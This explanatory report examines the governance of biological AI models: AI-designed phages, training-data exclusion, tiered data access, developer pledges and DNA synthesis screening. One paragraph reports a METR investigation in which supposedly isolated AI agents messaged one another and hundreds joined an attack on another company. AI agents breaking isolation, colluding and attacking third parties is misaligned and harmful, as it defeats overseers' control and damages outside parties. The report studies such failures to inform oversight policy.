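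The researchers used ΦX174, a phage that infects E. coli, as their template. Its genome has only 5,386 nucleotides, but some of its 11 genes overlap, so changing one nucleotide can affect more than one protein. The models generated thousands of genomes. The researchers built and tested 285, of which 16 worked, according to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025).

Each working phage differed from its nearest natural relative by 67 to 392 mutations. The most distant one shared 93% of its sequence with that relative and would be a new species under some definitions. A mixture of the new phages overcame E. coli strains that had become resistant to ΦX174.

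Simon Jackson, who leads a phage therapy group at Waikato University, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the working phages had picked up further mutations. Natural evolution apparently helped finish the designs.

King and Hie's team took precautions in the laboratory and in the choice of virus. They worked in dedicated safety cabinets, disposed of waste by special procedures and never took equipment out of the containment area. They used only harmless laboratory strains of bacteria. They also kept the part of the phage that determines which bacteria it can enter. In tests, all 16 phages grew in the intended strain and one close relative, but in none of six other strains. In the Science paper, the researchers urged others who do such work to "consult both safety and security professionals",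 as Common Dreams reported.

These measures made the experiment itself safe. The Arc Institute also counted data exclusion among its safeguards, writing that Evo "cannot generate human viral sequences" because of the data its developers had excluded. That may be fair for the model as published, but it is too strong for a model that anyone may download and alter. Hie acknowledged that bad actors could use modified versions, according to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026).

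Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, replied to the study in the same journal. They called the exclusion of human viruses commendable but warned that others could partly get round it. They considered it an open question how easily and how completely this could be done, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. They wrote that AI can now be used to compose viral genomes, but that "the governance to safely steer it" does not exist.

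Inglesby and Hanke also argued that scientists should not use such models to generate the genomes of pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants, because existing countermeasures might not contain the result. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* quotes them on this point. They wanted new oversight, possibly from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the World Health Organization. InnovATEBIO's *Novel Viruses Designed by Artificial Intelligence* reports that Hanke also pointed to a recent NIH policy that prohibits some experiments.

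Hie told Stanford University that existing pathogens are a greater danger than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. He added that developers can build safety checks into AI, which is impossible with natural evolution. He also expects tools like Evo 2 to help people defend against natural pandemics and deliberate attacks, and considers free availability essential to getting results quickly.

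Hie is mostly talking about which danger is more likely today, while Inglesby and Hanke are worried about how bad a rarer event could be. An attacker may well find a known pathogen easier to use, but doctors may already have vaccines, tests or treatments for it and might have none for a new one. Both arguments can be correct, and Hie's doesn't remove the reason for oversight.

The low success rate is somewhat reassuring for now. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, told the Science Media Centre that he considers the risk lower than with ordinary language models, because someone has to test every design in a laboratory and most designs fail. Even with a small, harmless and thoroughly studied virus, about 94% of an expert team's chosen designs failed. García Ojalvo also doubts that the models will improve dramatically, because genome data is limited.

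Hie is now working on longer genomes and on better control over the results, so later attempts may have a different success rate from this first one. The team's restraint reassured Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, but he saw "no guarantee" that every other scientist would be as careful.

### What exclusion costs a developer

Excluding certain virus data from training did little to limit Evo 2 outside the study of viruses. Without that data, the model still assessed mutations in a human cancer gene and helped design working phages. ESM3's losses were likewise on virus-related benchmarks, and the protein its developers showcased was unrelated to viruses.

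The exclusion of virus data from Evo 2 makes the model less useful for vaccine research and other virology. Plant and animal scientists also lose out, because the exclusion covers the viruses of crops and livestock. This weakens one of Hie's arguments for openness. He presents Evo 2 as a defence against pandemics, but the developers deliberately made the published model weak on the viruses most likely to cause one.

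The Arc Institute gives Evo 2 away, so it lost no sales by excluding certain virus data from training. NVIDIA offers the model through its software platform and benefits when scientists run large models on its processors, whether or not those models were trained on virus data.

The commercial cost to EvolutionaryScale of excluding virus data was probably small too, though the company published no figures to confirm this. Many drug developers want proteins that attach to human targets, such as the five in cancer and immunology that the team later chose at Biohub. Customers could also adapt ESM3 using their own data, so they were not limited to the company's training data. Vaccine and antiviral developers had the most reason to choose a competitor whose model was trained on viruses.

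Most developers of biology models therefore lose little by excluding data as a safeguard, and much less than they would by withholding a popular product. This makes the safeguard easier for other developers to copy. It also means that EvolutionaryScale's decision is weak evidence of whether the company would have accepted a safeguard that made it lose important customers.

### Controls on new pathogen data

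The Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale each decided on its own which data were too dangerous to use. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, that society should control a narrow set of new pathogen data before it reaches developers.

The proposal grew out of a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where geneticists discussed the safety of combining DNA from different organisms. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls afterwards. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed a framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe their own scheme as a way to design the controls the group had called for. The researchers therefore endorsed the general aim, but not necessarily each detail of the scheme.

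The scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels. The level assigned to data depends on what an AI model could be expected to learn from it. The levels have a similar name to laboratory biosafety levels but are otherwise unrelated to them.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of particular concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None, with optional monitoring |
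| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Worrying traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Traits that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest version of that environment |

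The controls at the upper levels come from medicine, where researchers often need to analyse patients' records but may not take copies away. In England, OpenSAFELY lets approved researchers run their programs on the records and receive only results that have passed a check. The United States built a similar system for COVID-19 data. Bloomfield and colleagues want the same arrangement for the most hazardous pathogen data. Unlike simple exclusion, this would let a vaccine researcher train a model on data that Evo 2's developers had to leave out.

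That researcher would have to give up some openness in return. The weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data should stay inside the secure environment, so nobody could publish them as the Arc Institute published Evo 2's. For other models, the authors expect controls to make open release easier. If hazardous new data stay under control, developers have less reason to worry about misuse of their weights.

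The US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their planned data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues consider it "likely inappropriate" for scientists to regulate themselves throughout the process, because people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work. They also want the rules to bind private companies, which many earlier US policies on biological research did not cover.

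One objection is that secure environments are expensive to run, even for ordinary statistics. These would also need enough computing power to train large AI models, which existing health systems have not shown they can provide. The authors suggest that Congress pay to build a shared platform and that user fees help run it. Without such funding, small laboratories would find it hardest to comply, giving rich institutions another advantage.

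The scheme also conflicts with open science practices. Scientists have complained that the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months and make seemingly arbitrary decisions. The promised deadlines and appeals are meant to address these problems, but nobody has tested them. In August 2026, *Developments in AI designed viruses*, a BMJ Group opinion piece on the AI-designed phages, argued that such research must be done in the open.

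An outbreak would worsen the conflict, because researchers everywhere would need data on a dangerous virus immediately. The authors propose lifting restrictions on data about pathogens that are causing a serious outbreak. That exception would help only if officials could apply it within days, and they could not take the data back after releasing it.

Bloomfield and colleagues also base the scheme on the assumption that a model needs particular kinds of data to gain particular dangerous abilities, and they acknowledge that the evidence for this is early. If models could learn the same things from large amounts of less restricted data, the levels would have to change. The controls would not restrict hazardous data that are already public. The blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the scheme as a complement to Carter and Butchello's framework, which restricts access to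 the tools themselves.

Political support is uncertain too. In late 2025, the White House announced the Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets, and Axios described the administration's approach to AI as "move fast". Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH write a first version of the rules if Congress does not act. Such rules would probably reach only the institutions that the NIH funds, so a private company like EvolutionaryScale could still decide what data to leave out of training.

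## Pledges by protein designers and by AI companies

*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) is a public statement in which protein designers make ten voluntary commitments about how they will build biological AI models. Its 186 signatories include Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who worked on Evo 2, and Alex Rives, who co-founded EvolutionaryScale, the developer of ESM3. Large AI companies have also been making joint commitments since 2023. Members of both groups mostly judge for themselves whether they are keeping their commitments.

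### How the protein designers came to make a pledge

The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety in Seattle on 25 October 2023. It invited academics, companies, funders, science publishers and the White House science office. Afterwards, the institute committed to helping write voluntary guidelines for the field, according to its *Results from our summit on responsible AI*.

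Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, helped prepare the statement that followed. He told GeekWire (2024) that the organisers' explicit model was Asilomar, the 1975 meeting on combining DNA from different organisms. The Asilomar recommendations gained force when the US National Institutes of Health made them conditions of its grants. No funder has done that for the protein designers' statement, so the comparison is only partly apt, although Haydon said he expected researchers to work closely with funders, publishers and policymakers.

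The organisers published the statement on 8 March 2024 with the names of more than 100 senior scientists from more than 20 countries, as UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) reported. A week later the statement had 154 names, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). Only 32 more people had joined by April 2025.

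The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the signatories as scientists who lead research teams. They include the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker, as well as people at Microsoft, Moderna, Novo Nordisk and Ginkgo Bioworks. Only researchers who develop these AI tools may sign, but anyone may join a separate list of supporters.

Signatories speak for themselves, not for their employers. This matters most in companies, where an executive may overrule a scientist who signed. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signers, and a spokesperson referred GeekWire to Google's AI principles and to the expert consultation on AlphaFold. Two people at Google DeepMind had signed by April 2025.

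### What the ten commitments ask

Signatories promise to do research that benefits society, to avoid research likely to do more harm than good, and to help in emergencies such as disease outbreaks. They commit to buying DNA only from manufacturers that screen orders, and to helping improve the screening. They also promise to keep evaluating their own software, try to reduce "all meaningful safety and security risks", and support better evaluation methods. Finally, they agree to meet regularly in secure settings, report worrying research practices, communicate the risks and benefits of their work, and revise the commitments when necessary.

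The commitment on evaluating software is the most directly relevant to release. A signatory could fulfil it by testing a model before publication, fixing any meaningful risk, and limiting the release if it cannot fix one. But the signatories did not define a meaningful risk, choose a test or set a capability threshold. Each signatory is meant to carry out the commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them", and the suggested methods are only examples.

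The accompanying principles also favour publication. Under them, release decisions should start from scientific openness, and nobody should exaggerate a risk to justify secrecy. The signatories believe the benefits of openly sharing methods strongly outweigh the risks. They reason that a designed protein can't hurt anyone until someone makes it, so DNA manufacturing is a key checkpoint. A laboratory could therefore test a model, conclude that screening at that stage would stop most misuse, and publish the weights without breaking its promise.

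The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the commitments. Signatories may report a colleague to the "appropriate authorities", but the commitments create no panel to hear complaints and no procedure for removing a name. A scientist who breached them would lose the good opinion of colleagues. That could matter in a field this small, because the same people review one another's papers and grant applications, but colleagues would first have to agree that a breach had occurred.

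### The January 2025 workshop

The signatories' promise to keep meeting led to a workshop in Washington on 10 January 2025. Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that share protein-design software, organised it with partners including the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes four sessions, on changes in biosecurity, pandemic preparedness, regulation of the step from digital design to physical product, and how to carry out the commitments.

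*Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), published that June, recommended DNA screening that can cope with AI-designed sequences, an assessment of the risks and benefits of different design capabilities, and lasting forums where scientists and policy specialists can talk. These recommendations gave the community a programme of work, but did not turn the promise about evaluating software into a rule on when to withhold a model.

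Ten months after the launch, the community was still working out how to tell a risky tool from a harmless one. Members of Rosetta Commons made the same point in a comment to the US government's AI Safety Institute. The comment drew on meetings in August and November 2024 and a survey of researchers. The members wrote that there was little empirical evidence about the risks of computational research and no robust way to collect it. They also warned that even non-binding government guidance can burden research through the incentives it creates.

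The lack of evidence is a good reason not to impose strict rules on every protein model. But it also makes the commitment to reduce meaningful risks easy to meet, because a developer who doesn't know of any such risk has nothing to reduce. Developers have promised to help supply the missing evidence, and they are among the people best placed to do so.

### What AI companies have promised together

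The joint promises of the large AI companies mostly concern general-purpose models.

| Promise | What it includes that bears on biology | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Testing before release, partly by independent experts, for dangers that include biological misuse | The companies themselves; outsiders can score what they disclose | Bad publicity |
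| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Published thresholds for severe risks, and no release if safeguards cannot keep a model below them | Each company, against its own policy | Bad publicity |
| Frontier Model Forum's work on biological safeguards | Research on safeguards, shared among developers | No outside body | No public penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The auditor, and an overseer whom the president appoints | No legal penalty |
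| UK AI Biosecurity Lab, October 2026 | Model credits, access to models and technical help | The Lab, which would notice if help did not arrive | No announced penalty |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the 2023 commitments, and other companies later brought the total to 16. The testing commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the leading ones of that summer, so they largely left out specialised protein and DNA models, which can matter for biosecurity even when they are small.

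In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric and public evidence to score how well all 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Poor security would matter for biology because a thief could run a stolen model without the developer's filters or vetting.

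The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a zero means that the public has no evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it by protecting its weights well without disclosing how.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments went further by promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States and Europe. Each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies with equally capable models could make opposite decisions without either breaking its promise.

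Competing AI developers share knowledge about biological safeguards through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The Forum says its members have committed to researching, implementing, validating and sharing these safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) addresses the risk that AI agents could help people choose and operate specialised tools, reproduce those tools, or get round the restrictions on them. Such guidance can help a company that wants to act responsibly, but it puts little pressure on one that doesn't, because the Forum does not inspect companies.

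The accord of 29 September 2026 differs in providing for an external auditor. Donald Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. How much an auditor could learn about biological risk would depend on its expertise and what the company let it see.

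### Evaluators from outside the company

Some companies already let outside specialists test their models before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has tested OpenAI models with questions ranging from general biology to practical laboratory troubleshooting. In one published assessment, it concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. SecureBio could not tell whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user, because it had not tested this systematically.

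This is more useful than a company's assurance that its model is safe, because readers learn what an independent group found and what it didn't test. But SecureBio could only advise OpenAI, which decided whether to release the models. An evaluator that depends on a company for early access also has some reason to avoid conflict with it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed closer scrutiny in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could follow a model through development instead of seeing it only shortly before launch. They could also check whether safeguards work in practice as described in the system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards at release.

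Outside investigators can learn a lot about how a company's AI systems behave. In August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a computer-security evaluation. About 700 of them had joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. METR investigated only after the harm was done, and the case involved hacking, not biology. Embedded evaluators might catch a problem earlier, but neither company's pledge lets them stop a release, and a company that withdrew their access would mainly risk criticism.

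### Support for the UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to £200 million between them, according to the government's announcement as republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer.

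The companies' contribution is mostly in kind. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic has promised "up to" £100 million in model credits, which sets no minimum, along with trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind's scientists will collaborate on research, and the company "will look to provide" access to its Gemini and specialist models. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will offer its models and expertise.

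Unlike cash, model credits can be spent only on the donor's services, and providing those services may cost the donor much less than the credits' stated value. Credits could still be very useful to scientists who need to run large models. The promise is also easier to check than one about responsible development, because the Lab will know whether it has received the credits. The announcement includes no timetable for the companies' contributions and no penalty for failing to deliver them.

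These pledges fund defences against biological threats, including any that AI makes worse, but they too place no limits on what the companies sell or publish. The government is funding evaluation separately. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, will receive an extra £120 million in the same package.

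The arrangement brings the government and the companies closer together. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) points out that Matt Clifford, Anthropic's head of international affairs, who welcomed the Lab, was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser. A government whose biosecurity work relies on donated models may find it harder to be strict with the donors, although the Lab itself is not a regulator.

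### How many developers use safeguards

The most widely quoted figure on biological AI is that only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards. It comes from a dataset by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov gave the figure as fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. They counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards. The most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

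That dataset includes models from before the protein designers' statement, so it can't show whether the statement changed anything. A later survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, is more helpful because it covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, six months after the statement's launch. It found documented safeguards on 3.2% of them. Developers reported a formal risk assessment before release for 2.5% and a test for dangerous abilities for 2.3%.

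The average combines two kinds of developer with very different rates. Of the leading general-purpose language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of all the other models, or about 17. About six of those 17 had filtered their training data, including Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3.

Epoch AI's researchers searched academic databases, found about 34,000 candidate papers, and used language models to select the relevant ones and extract details. They checked by hand every model that the software flagged as having a safeguard, but fully reviewed only 72 of the most notable models. They could therefore have missed safeguards that the software overlooked or that developers never mentioned in a paper, and they didn't assess whether any safeguard worked.

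Releasing a model without safeguards doesn't necessarily break the pledge. Many models in the survey predict things like how a drug attaches to a protein, and a careful developer might reasonably conclude that they need no safeguards. But that wouldn't explain the lack of risk assessments, since the signatories promised to evaluate their software and communicate its risks. Some may have done so informally without publishing anything. The survey doesn't separate signatories from other developers, so it doesn't show whether signatories behave differently.

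Resources and attention probably explain more of the difference between 95% and 1.4% than the wording of the pledges does. Both groups promised to test their models. A few rich companies make the leading language models and employ safety staff. Universities make most of the biology models, and a small research group may have no one whose job is to think about misuse.

The Global Risk Index, the survey by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, focused on the more dangerous tools. Its researchers narrowed a list of 1,131 tools (Chan and colleagues gave 1,107) to 57 advanced ones in eight categories, from protein engineering to vaccine design. They rated each tool for abilities that could help an attacker and for maturity and availability, then combined the ratings (RAND, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*; Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological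 Tools*). They classed 13 tools as "Red", the highest level of concern, and 15 as "Amber".

The finding that 61.5% of the highest-risk tools were fully open is therefore based on eight tools out of 13, and one tool more or less would change the figure by almost eight percentage points. If availability raised a tool's combined score, open tools were also more likely to be placed in the Red group. The percentage is too unreliable to support claims about biology models in general, but eight openly available tools of high concern are still a problem because their developers cannot recall them.

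Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a single survey soon goes out of date. RAND is building an observatory to keep the index current, with public summaries and more detailed information for governments. It also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate their own tool's risk and find suitable safeguards, but it does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate.

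Sentinel Bio funded both Epoch AI surveys, supported Carter and Butchello's work on managed access and was a partner in the Washington events. Much of the evidence and many of the proposals come from a small group of people who already take the danger seriously, though that is no reason to reject the findings.

### Managed access and the case for open release

Carter and Butchello wrote their January 2026 framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative because many developers had promised to deal with risks but had little practical help in identifying them. They began with six interviews with developers and funders who had used or considered managed access, then held 15 more interviews and a workshop on a draft. The framework has four risk levels.

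| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may receive the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or DNA sequences, not validated by experiment | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Those users, if they also have a reason to need the tool | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
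| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Those users, if a specific project requires the tool | Identifiable users with a reason to need the tool |

To assign a tool to a level, a developer starts with the harm that someone could do with it. Carter and Butchello then suggest a higher level if the model uses new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or applies to a wide range of organisms. They don't give a formula for weighing these factors, so two developers could put the same tool at different levels.

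The checks build on one another. An institutional email address or membership of a relevant group may be enough to establish an affiliation. To confirm a reason for access, the developer might hold a video call, inspect an identity document and look for publications or other signs of scientific work. To verify a specific project, it could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello adapted these steps from DNA manufacturers' customer checks, but manufacturers check risky orders more strictly because they ship physical material.

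AlphaFold 3 closely resembles the framework's example of level 1, so the framework would allow Google DeepMind to give the weights to everyone. The company instead checks applicants, much as the framework recommends for level 2. This mismatch fits the evidence that its restrictions were mainly commercial.

Evo 2 looks more like the example at level 2, or at a higher level now that researchers have built working phages with it. At level 2, the Arc Institute would give the weights only to identifiable users, but it had published them for everyone almost a year before the framework appeared. The release therefore falls short of one voluntary standard but meets much of another, the protein designers' statement, because the Evo 2 developers excluded hazardous data, tested the result and told users what they had found.

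Universities and funders reward academic developers for releasing models openly, which gives them a practical reason to object to managed access. A scientist's career depends partly on how many others use and cite their work, and a model that anyone can download is easier to build on. Epoch AI's later survey included 253 models adapted from existing ones, and 58 of them started from ESM-2, an earlier protein model from the same research line as ESM3. A group that makes people apply for its model may lose some users and citations to a group that doesn't.

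Cost also favors open release. Posting a file on a public website costs a laboratory almost nothing, but running an API means paying for computers, and for someone to maintain them and vet users, after the grant has ended. Carter and Butchello accept much of this. They want funders to provide free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms that would check users for many laboratories.

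Biologists already accept such checks in some areas. Researchers must register with an institutional email address and agree to terms before they can use GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Developers still used its data to train 38 of the models in Epoch AI's survey. Access to human genome data is usually more restricted. In both cases a shared institution handles the applications, so individual scientists do not have to run the system.

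A shared platform would also make monitoring easier. Its staff could notice an unusual number or pattern of requests, and basic checks on users could make it harder for automated AI agents to reach a tool unnoticed. But the platform would control only the models that developers chose to put on it. A laboratory could still post its model's weights elsewhere and reach more people, unless funders or journals required managed access for the riskier tools.

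## DNA manufacturers and their voluntary screening standard

The protein designers' argument for publishing their methods openly depends on DNA manufacturers refusing dangerous orders. Manufacturers have regulated themselves since 2009, longer than any AI company, so their record shows how well a voluntary standard works over time. By 2026, the heads of several of these companies were asking Congress to pass a law.

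Unlike the developer of a downloadable model, a DNA manufacturer knows who is placing an order and what they want to make. Synthesis screening uses both pieces of information. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy for the Institute for Progress think tank, describes how staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, compared it with more than 200 other ways to interrupt a biological attack, including controls on pipettes and safety cabinets. None looked as promising to them. Almost every route to an engineered pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and a sequence reveals more about a buyer's purpose than an order for ordinary equipment does. The industry is also fairly small, with roughly 200 companies making gene-length DNA, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union.

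### The consortium and its protocol

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus chemically, without a natural sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed in the United States as a series of reactive steps by government and private organisations. Public concern grew in 2006, when The Guardian reported how easily someone could obtain pathogen DNA, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (Engineering Biology Research Consortium, 2022).

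Five manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009: Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. GEN reported at the time that they produced 80% of all synthesised genes. The US government published its own guidance, also voluntary, the following year.

The consortium's members follow a Harmonized Screening Protocol. DNA2.0, now called ATUM, explained in *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* that each company compares the complete sequence of every gene order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens. Each company also checks that the customer is a real person or organisation with a legitimate use for the product. If the software flags a sequence, a specialist looks at the order and may ask the customer for more information. The companies keep records so that investigators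 can trace a suspicious order later.

The consortium updated the protocol in 2017 and has promised to keep revising it as international standards change. It announced through SynBioBeta that its membership was growing internationally. Members now range from start-ups to multinationals in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and China.

Two companies that follow the same protocol may still reach different decisions. Many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones, and companies screen against different databases because no government had issued a sufficiently detailed list of dangerous sequences by mid-2026. This also makes screening accuracy hard to measure. In response, a consortium working group developed a prototype set of test sequences, described in *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*. A separate voluntary body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk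 Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk since 2024. Manufacturers had repeatedly asked governments to fill this gap, and dues from industry members now help pay for the consortium's work.

### How much of the market screens

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has estimated that consortium members account for 80% of the global DNA synthesis market, which would leave about one order in five unscreened. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) also gives 20% as the experts' estimate of the unscreened share. Two of the paper's three writers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for mandatory screening.

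The figure is a rough measure of screening because a company's share of sales can differ from its share of orders, some companies outside the consortium screen, and a member can check an order badly. GEN gave the same percentage for the five founders in 2009, and the industry has since grown and spread to more countries. The consortium has apparently grown with the market but not increased its share.

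Sentinel Bio's staff and the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande modelled how much that gap matters. In their model, an attacker may give up before ordering, order from a company that screens, or try again after a refusal. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% made little difference, because the attacker could still easily find one that did not. The benefit rose quickly once coverage passed 50% to 60%. IFP therefore sets a target of more than 80% of companies by 2030. This is harder to reach than 80% of the market, which a few large manufacturers could supply. The results depend on probabilities the modellers chose, which no one can check against real attacks because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

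Membership and public promises are also weak evidence of how well a company screens. Under the Biden administration's 2024 framework, manufacturers that wanted to sell to federally funded researchers only had to attest that they screened. Independent test purchases have since shown that screening across the industry is inadequate, even at some companies that claim to do it. However, specialists dispute one study's methods, and other studies remain unpublished for security reasons.

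The protein designers promised to buy DNA only from manufacturers that screen. That promise rewards careful companies but has no effect on a buyer who wants to avoid being checked, which weakens the designers' case for open publication.

### What it costs to check an order

Comparing a sequence with a database is cheap, and several good programs are free. Checking a customer takes longer because someone may have to look up publications, confirm an employer and consult sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which checking each customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate as the human ones.

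Suppose a new customer orders a gene for $140, the middle of the $70 to $210 range that IFP gives for a typical order. For illustration, assume the manufacturer would make a 15% profit, or $21, before paying for any checks.

| Check | Cost | Share of the $140 price | Share of the illustrative $21 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer check by a human reviewer | $14.04 | 10% | 67% |
| Customer check with AI assistance | $1.18 | 0.8% | 6% |
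| Legitimacy check on a flagged order | €100 | Most of it | Several times the profit |

The €100 figure comes from RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which uses it as a cautious assumption and notes that some companies put the cost of a customer check at about $20. Even at $20, the check would use up nearly all the profit on this order. Checking a returning customer costs much less per order. If the same person placed ten orders, another illustrative number, one manual check would cost about $1.40 an order.

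The expense therefore falls mainly on small orders from new customers and on orders that software flags. Flagged orders often come from scientists with legitimate reasons to study pathogens, who may have to wait while the manufacturer confirms their identity. A competitor that skips the checks could sell the same gene for $14 less, keep the difference as profit, or ship it sooner. Manufacturers compete mainly on quality, price and speed, so screening can put a company at a disadvantage on the last two.

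The company that pays for screening gets only a tiny part of the benefit. If screening prevents an epidemic, everyone gains, including competitors that didn't screen and their customers. A manufacturer that fails to screen may also escape blame, because misused DNA is hard to trace without good records. NTI adds that the fixed costs of screening become a bigger burden as the price of DNA falls.

None of this proves that many customers leave because of screening. RAND Europe based its estimates of lost and relocated research on interviews and simplified assumptions about how organisations respond to small changes in cost. Some customers prefer a company that screens. Sentinel Bio's staff spoke to a German manufacturer that had bought a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Those customers valued screening because a funder required it, so the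 example supports rules more than relying on the market.

### Why manufacturers asked for a law

Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA manufacturer that screens its orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he asks Congress for "a level playing field" so that safety no longer depends on each company "voluntarily choosing safety over revenue". A law would make his competitors pay for the same checks.

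Manufacturers also want to know how much screening is enough. Hovde and colleagues interviewed manufacturers and the scientists who buy from them, and nearly all named uncertainty about screening as the biggest burden. Manufacturers did not know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists could not predict which orders a company would flag or what documents it would request.

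A competitor's mistake can also damage the reputation of a manufacturer that screens every order perfectly. Industry representatives told researchers that the public could turn against all of the companies after a near miss, even if no one was hurt.

Many of these companies joined an open letter asking Congress to legally require the screening that the consortium's members had promised to do voluntarily. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates it to the evening of 3 June 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published the text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included Gammack and Twist Bioscience chief executive Emily Leproust, as well as ATUM's chief technology officer and James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium's board.

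Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI also signed. NSCEB (2026), the US commission on emerging biotechnology, counted 69 signatories that week, and more people signed later.

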